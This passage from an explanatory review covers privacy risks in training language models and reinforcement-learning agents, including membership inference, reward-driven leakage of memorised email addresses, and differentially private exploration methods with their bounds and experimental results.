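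Across 15 students trained on maths, medical questions or programming, the attack's mean AUC was 0.875. The best earlier attack on each student averaged 0.614, but this rose to 0.826 when Lu and colleagues applied the earlier attacks to the same sampled answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the student's own answers instead of the reference answer.

Hiding the token probabilities didn't stop the attack. A version that used only the student's text had AUCs from 0.66 to 0.85. Self-distillation, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the original student that can see the reference answer, leaked less at every stage of training, but the AUC still rose as training continued.

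Training only a small set of added weights lowered the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.79, but the students also gained less skill. When Lu and colleagues added noise under a formal privacy guarantee, the AUC fell to about 0.5, and the students gained even less skill.

### Harmless rewards can bring back old secrets

Reward training can also expose data from an earlier stage of training. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, rewarded three language models for correctly answering 1,052 factual questions, such as the birthday of a little-known person. The training questions contained no email addresses. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, a company whose emails became public during an investigation. They excluded addresses that followed an obvious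 pattern, such as first name and surname, because a model could guess them.

They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew, without naming anyone:

| Model | Of 200 addresses, before | After | Real addresses listed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

The models weren't simply guessing more often. Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 people with Enron addresses, and in the training run they plotted, the model never produced any of the invented addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused to answer exactly as often as before, so fewer refusals don't explain its result. Rewarding a model for recalling rare facts may have made it better at recalling other kinds of rare information, including private details it had memorised long before.

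The table may overstate the typical effect, because the figures come from the point in training at which each model recalled the most addresses. The experiment also covers only one company and one type of personal data. It did not include models trained to copy the same facts instead of being rewarded for them, so it can't show whether training with rewards causes more leakage. It does show that a developer should test for leaks again after fine-tuning, even if the new data are harmless, since the usual checks of reasoning and refusals would have missed this leak.

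### When there is no outside checker

In these language-model experiments, the training signal came from outside the model, either from a program that compared answers with a key or from a teacher that had already seen the reference solution. A model that trains on its own majority vote gets no information from a key or reference solution, so it can't leak either one, though its training questions could still leave a trace.

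Training on a majority vote can make a model certain even of wrong answers, as He and colleagues found. An auditor could use this to test whether a question was in the training data, by asking it many times before and after training and measuring how much more often the answers agreed. The test would not require a checker, and it could work even when the majority answer was wrong. Like the audit by Liu and colleagues, it would probably fail on questions the model already answered the same way every time. Nobody in these studies tried it, but the possibility matters for a service that trains on its users' questions, because a question can describe a user's illness or debts even if the model answers it wrongly.

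## Can an agent explore and still protect the people in its data?

A developer can guard against membership inference by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that changing any one person's data would have little effect on the result. This is hard to combine with exploration, because an exploring agent depends on rare observations, and the noise has to obscure those the most.

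### What the guarantee promises

Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta .$$

The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure and is set to zero in many proofs. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. With $\epsilon = 1$, it can make the result at most about 2.7 times as likely, and with $\epsilon = 8$, almost 3,000 times as likely.

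Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) point out in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* that the inequality also limits membership inference. The share of members that an attack catches can be at most $e^\epsilon$ times its false-alarm rate, plus $\delta$. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and $\epsilon = 1$, that is about 0.27%, whereas Peng and colleagues caught 58% of members in an unprotected robot model. With $\epsilon = 8$, the limit is above 100%, so it rules out nothing at that false-alarm rate. Real attacks may catch far fewer members than the limit allows, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

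The plain definition doesn't suit an agent that gives people individual advice, such as how much insulin to take. A good dose depends on the patient's blood sugar, so anyone who sees all the doses learns something about each patient. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier proof that meaningful privacy of this kind makes regret grow in proportion to the number of people, even when each person needs only one decision. Such an agent never catches up with the best policy, because it loses about the same amount on each new person.

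Joint differential privacy solves this by leaving a person's own recommendations out of the comparison. If $M_{-k}$ stands for everything the agent recommends to people other than person $k$, then

$$\Pr[M_{-k}(D)\in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-k}(D')\in E] + \delta$$

must hold whenever $D$ and $D'$ differ only in person $k$'s data. Even if all the other patients compare notes, they learn little about her, provided she keeps her own doses to herself. She still has to trust whoever runs the agent, because it receives her raw data.

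Local differential privacy removes that need for trust. Each person's device randomly alters the data before sending them, and the first inequality must hold for any two records the device could have started with. For the tidying robot, each household could be treated as one person. Under joint privacy, the company would hold the raw recordings, but the robots in other homes would reveal little about that household, whereas under local privacy, the robot would add noise to its records before they left the home.

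The billboard lemma gives one way to achieve joint privacy. If the company publicly posts noisy statistics that satisfy the plain definition, each robot can combine them with exact data from its own home, and the whole system is jointly private.

### Why noise hurts most where the agent explores

A standard way to make a count private is to add noise in proportion to the largest change one person can make to it. If one household can add up to 10 to the count for a place, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 14 to achieve $\epsilon = 1$.

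A place with 10 visits might then appear to have 24, which lowers a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ from 0.32 to 0.20. It might also appear to have −4, for which the formula is undefined. The same noise changes the bonus for a place with 10,000 visits by less than 0.1%. But a count bonus matters most at rarely visited places, where the noise can be larger than the count.

Better-designed noise can't remove this conflict, because privacy requires a place visited by only one household to look almost the same as an unvisited one, while a count bonus is meant to tell them apart.

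### Counting visits in private

The agent built by Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, explores with private counts and pays itself an extra bonus to make up for the noise. It works in small environments where the agent can list every state. After each episode, it updates its counts as follows:

1. It adds noise to blocks of episodes instead of to each new total. The total after 13 episodes, for example, is the sum of a block of 8, a block of 4 and a block of 1. Each person appears in only a few blocks, so the noise grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.
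2. It adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative and the counts of possible next states add up to the count for the action. The estimated chances of each next state are then proper probabilities.
3. It raises every count slightly, so that with high probability no count is below the truth.
4. It computes a bonus with an added term for the privacy noise.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, a simplified version of the bonus is

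$$b \approx \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{H^2 S}{\epsilon\, n},$$

where $n$ is the private count, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $S$ the number of states. With $S = 10$, $H = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the two terms are:

| Private count | Ordinary term | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

An episode can earn at most 10 here, so the agent treats any action tried fewer than about 100 times as one that might earn the full 10. It therefore has to try rare actions many more times than an ordinary agent would, which requires data from more people.

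Qiao and Wang proved that the total regret after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{S A H^2 T} + \frac{S^2 A H^3}{\epsilon},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The first part matches the best that any agent can achieve without privacy. Earlier private agents had a first part larger by a factor of at least $\sqrt{H}$, because they didn't use the estimated variance of future rewards to set the bonus.

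The second part doesn't grow with $T$, so its share of the loss shrinks towards zero, but this can take a long time. With $S = 10$, $A = 4$, $H = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the second part is 400,000. The first part reaches that size only after about 40 million steps, or 4 million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent can lose at most 1 per step, so the bound is above the maximum possible loss until about 440,000 steps. That is 44,000 episodes, or 44,000 households if each episode came from a different one.

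Under local privacy, the second part becomes $S^2 A\sqrt{H^5 T}/\epsilon$. It grows as fast as the first part, so more data never make it negligible, and in the same example it is always 2,000 times as large. It is this large because each device has to add enough noise to hide its household's data without help from the others. Each device's noise has a standard deviation of about 42 for every count, and over 10,000 households the standard deviation of the noise in the total reaches about 4,200.

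Qiao and Wang tested both forms of privacy in a simulation called RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the larger reward is at the right-hand end and hard to reach. They ran each agent five times, with 50,000 episodes of 20 steps in each run. Joint privacy added only a small, roughly constant amount of regret, much less than one might expect from the formula. With local privacy, the agent took far longer to approach the best policy.

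*Secure Reinforcement Learning via Shuffle Privacy Model* (Bai, Talebi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise in which a trusted shuffler mixes the messages from a batch of users before the company sees them. This makes each message harder to trace to its sender, so users can add less noise. The agent doubles the batch size at each stage and discards the data from earlier stages, which stops the noise from building up.

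The privacy part of its regret is $S^3 A H^6/\epsilon$, which also doesn't grow with time. But in the running example it is 4 billion, and the local figure exceeds that only after about 100 million episodes. These are both upper bounds, so they don't settle which agent would do better in practice, but the advantage that Bai and colleagues claim over local privacy may appear only in very long runs.

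### Exploration noise that also hides people

Some agents explore by adding noise to their own estimates, and this noise can protect people as well. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) estimates the value of each action at the start of an episode, adds a random number to each estimate and then picks the action that looks best. The random number has variance

$$\frac{\beta_k}{n+1}, \qquad \beta_k = \tfrac12 S H^3 \log(2HSAk),$$

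where $n$ counts earlier tries of the action at that step and $k$ is the number of the episode. Rarely tried actions get the most noise, so now and then one of them looks best and the agent tries it again. Privacy also needs the most noise there, so the two aims no longer conflict.

In June 2026, Lu, Gajane and colleagues proved in *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* that this algorithm needs no extra noise to be jointly private. In the running example, at episode 100, the noise for an action tried ten times before has a standard deviation of about 72, while one person's reward can change the average for that action by at most 0.1. The algorithm's regret stays the same because the algorithm is not modified.

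The size of $\epsilon$ is the difficulty. After $K$ episodes it is

$$\epsilon = x + 2\sqrt{x\log(1/\delta)}, \qquad x = \frac{2AK}{H^2\log(2HSA)} .$$

With the same ten states, four actions and ten steps, and $\delta$ at one in a million, this gives:

| Episodes | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 201 |

The guarantee is therefore strong only for very short runs. In the proof, the privacy loss falls as more people try an action, but the final formula assumes the worst case of a single earlier try. A sharper analysis could give a much smaller $\epsilon$ for common actions, though someone who tried an action nobody else tried would still be near the worst case.

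The proof also covers only rewards. It assumes that the two people being compared have the same states and actions. This could suit a survey in which only the answers are sensitive, but not a home, where the states show the rooms and who is in them. Lu and colleagues note that states can be sensitive too, and suggest limiting the size of the value estimates as a step towards protecting them. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) studies a related question for contextual bandits, in which each person needs only one decision. Its guarantee covers all the predictors and policies that the algorithm releases.

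### When the agent can't list every state

A robot with a camera can't keep a count for every possible image, so theorists have extended private exploration to agents that generalise between states. Luyo, Garcelon and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, assumed that a weighted sum of known features describes the environment. He and Zhou extended the theory in May 2026 to general sets of candidate value functions, which could include neural networks. The table shows how the bounds grow with the number of episodes $K$, leaving out all other factors:

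| Setting | Growth of regret | At a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint privacy, learning a linear model of the environment | $K^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| Joint privacy, learning values directly, linear or general | $K^{3/5}$ | 4,000 |
| Local privacy, learning a linear model of the environment | $K^{3/4}$ | 31,600 |

Luyo and colleagues couldn't find a local method for agents that learn values directly, and they suspect one would require a very different approach.

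He and Zhou's agent scores every candidate function $f$ by how much return it predicts from the start, minus how badly it fits the data so far, instead of using a bonus for each place. Including the predicted return encourages exploration, because an optimistic candidate keeps a high score until experience contradicts it. The agent then picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathrm{score}(f)}$. If two candidates score 10 and 8 and $\beta = 0.5$, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$ it does so only 52% of the time, which protects people better but makes exploration worse.

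The agent also updates its policy only once per batch of episodes. Every update that draws on a person's data uses up some of the privacy budget. With 10,000 episodes, batches of 100 reduce the number of updates from 10,000 to 100, so each update can use ten times as much of the budget.

This is mainly a theoretical advance. The agent has to score every candidate, which is impractical for a large network, and the only experiment is a small demonstration. He and Zhou also found errors in two earlier papers that claimed growth of $K^{1/2}$ for linear agents that learn values directly. Those proofs assumed that a summary of the data only grows, but privacy noise can make it shrink.

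### Private training for neural networks

Practical methods put the noise into the training updates. In January 2025, Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. A group of users each runs the current policy for one trajectory.
2. The program computes the update that each user's data would suggest, and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size.
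3. It averages these updates, adds noise and changes the policy.
4. It discards the data, so that each user affects only one update.

The guarantee covers the published policy as well as the actions that other people receive. Rio and colleagues compared the method with ordinary PPO. In the table, the noise level is relative to the most that one user can contribute to an update:

| Task | Ordinary return | Lower noise: level, return | Higher noise: level, return |
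|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 493 | 1.0, 496 | 3.0, 376 |
| Acrobot | −82 | 1.0, −83 | 3.0, −90 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,106 | 0.05, 1,549 | 0.1, 1,328 |
| Hopper | 2,208 | 0.05, 645 | 0.1, 809 |
| Insulin dosing, version 0 | 79 | 0.1, 110 | 0.5, 17 |
| Insulin dosing, version 1 | 100 | 0.1, 21 | 0.5, −25 |

On the two easiest tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, privacy barely reduced performance until $\epsilon$ fell close to 1. In the dosing tasks, which simulate patients with type 1 diabetes, the two noise levels correspond to an $\epsilon$ of about 38 and about 8. Rio and colleagues describe the effect on dosing as limited, but the average return at $\epsilon = 8$ was far lower in both versions. The results varied so much that the size of the loss is uncertain. Rio and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, but with a noise level of only 0.01, so the privacy guarantee is probably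 much weaker than in the dosing tasks.

On RiverSwim, the method did far better on average than an earlier private agent with a count bonus, though it was less stable. The bonuses that the proofs rely on are large, perhaps larger than a small task requires.

Zhao and colleagues adapted noisy updates to language models in October 2026. Their model answers each training question eight times, and a program rewards the correct answers. Training compares each answer with the other seven, so the rewards depend on one another. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine the eight answers into one update per question, limit its size and then add noise. Limiting each answer separately would let one question contribute eight times as much.

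They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters at $\epsilon = 8$. The control went through the same noisy training without the reward signal:

| Test | Before training | Control | Private training | Share of non-private gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 85% |
| GSM8K | 70.7% | 71.1% | 74.3% | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7% | 67.2% | 71.5% | 45% |

About half of the gain on MATH came from putting answers in the required format. On that test, reducing $\epsilon$ to 1 lowered the score by at most 1.2 percentage points. Privacy lowered scores only slightly on the two maths tests, partly because even non-private training added only three to four points. On CommonsenseQA, where the model could learn more, privacy removed more than half of the improvement. On the maths tests, private training with rewards beat private training on worked solutions by 2.3 to 3.8 points.

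This guarantee protects a question, not a person. Someone who contributes $k$ questions has the weaker guarantee

$$\epsilon_k = k\epsilon, \qquad \delta_k = k\,e^{(k-1)\epsilon}\,\delta .$$

With the settings for MATH, two questions from the same person raise $\epsilon$ from 8 to 16 and $\delta$ from about 0.00001 to 0.09. With three, $\delta$ exceeds 1, so the formula gives no guarantee. Starting from $\epsilon = 1$, three questions would still leave an $\epsilon$ of 3 and a $\delta$ of 0.0003. When the data could harm someone, Zhao and colleagues recommend grouping each person's questions and limiting their combined update.

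### What the guarantees leave out

No published method seems to make a deep curiosity bonus such as RND private. RND's bonus is the error of a network trained on everyone's observations, so there is no count to add noise to. Adding RND to the method of Rio and colleagues would break that method's privacy guarantee, because one household's recordings would change the predictor, which would change later households' bonuses and therefore their updates. The running averages that RND uses to rescale observations and bonuses would also carry information between households.

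A developer could train the predictor with noisy updates too, but this would bring back the problem with rare places. If only one household has an indoor aviary, a private predictor's error there must stay almost as high as if no robot had ever seen one. The bonus would hardly fade, so the robot would keep returning to something that could identify the family. The billboard lemma suggests a partial solution, in which each robot keeps an exact record of what it has seen in its own home and shares only noisy statistics. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have built such a robot.

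*PrivORL* (2025) comes closest to private curiosity. It generates a private synthetic dataset for training other agents and uses RND's error to favour unusual synthetic examples. But its RND networks score generated data, so they don't help an agent decide where to explore.

An agent without a task also needs more data. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved that preparing for any possible reward takes about $S$ times as many episodes as learning one known task, where $S$ is the number of states. The agent has to reach every state that some policy can reach with reasonable probability, so it can't skip private areas of a home just because they are rarely visited. Their analysis doesn't include privacy protection, which would presumably require even more episodes.

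Shared encoders can also leak private data. Zhao and colleagues start from a public model and protect only the small set of weights they add to it. If the robot company trained its encoder on household recordings without noise, a private policy would not hide what the encoder had memorised. The company would have to train the encoder privately as well, or use one trained without the recordings.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts that all the records share. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) tried to reconstruct the reward function from the behaviour of private agents. The reconstruction error didn't depend on $\epsilon$, so stronger privacy didn't hide the reward any better. A robot adapted to one home has a similar problem with the floor plan, which appears in every episode. Protecting the household as a whole wouldn't work either, because a robot that learned only from that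 household would have to behave almost as if it had learned nothing. It would be safer for the company to publish only the version from before the adaptation.

Bystanders are the hardest to protect. The theorems for joint and local privacy assume that each episode belongs to a different person, but a cleaner might appear in recordings from 50 homes. If each home has $\epsilon = 1$, the cleaner's guarantee could be as weak as $\epsilon = 50$. To limit the cleaner's total influence, the company would have to work out which recordings show the same person, perhaps with face recognition. The cleaner might want to keep that kind of information private.
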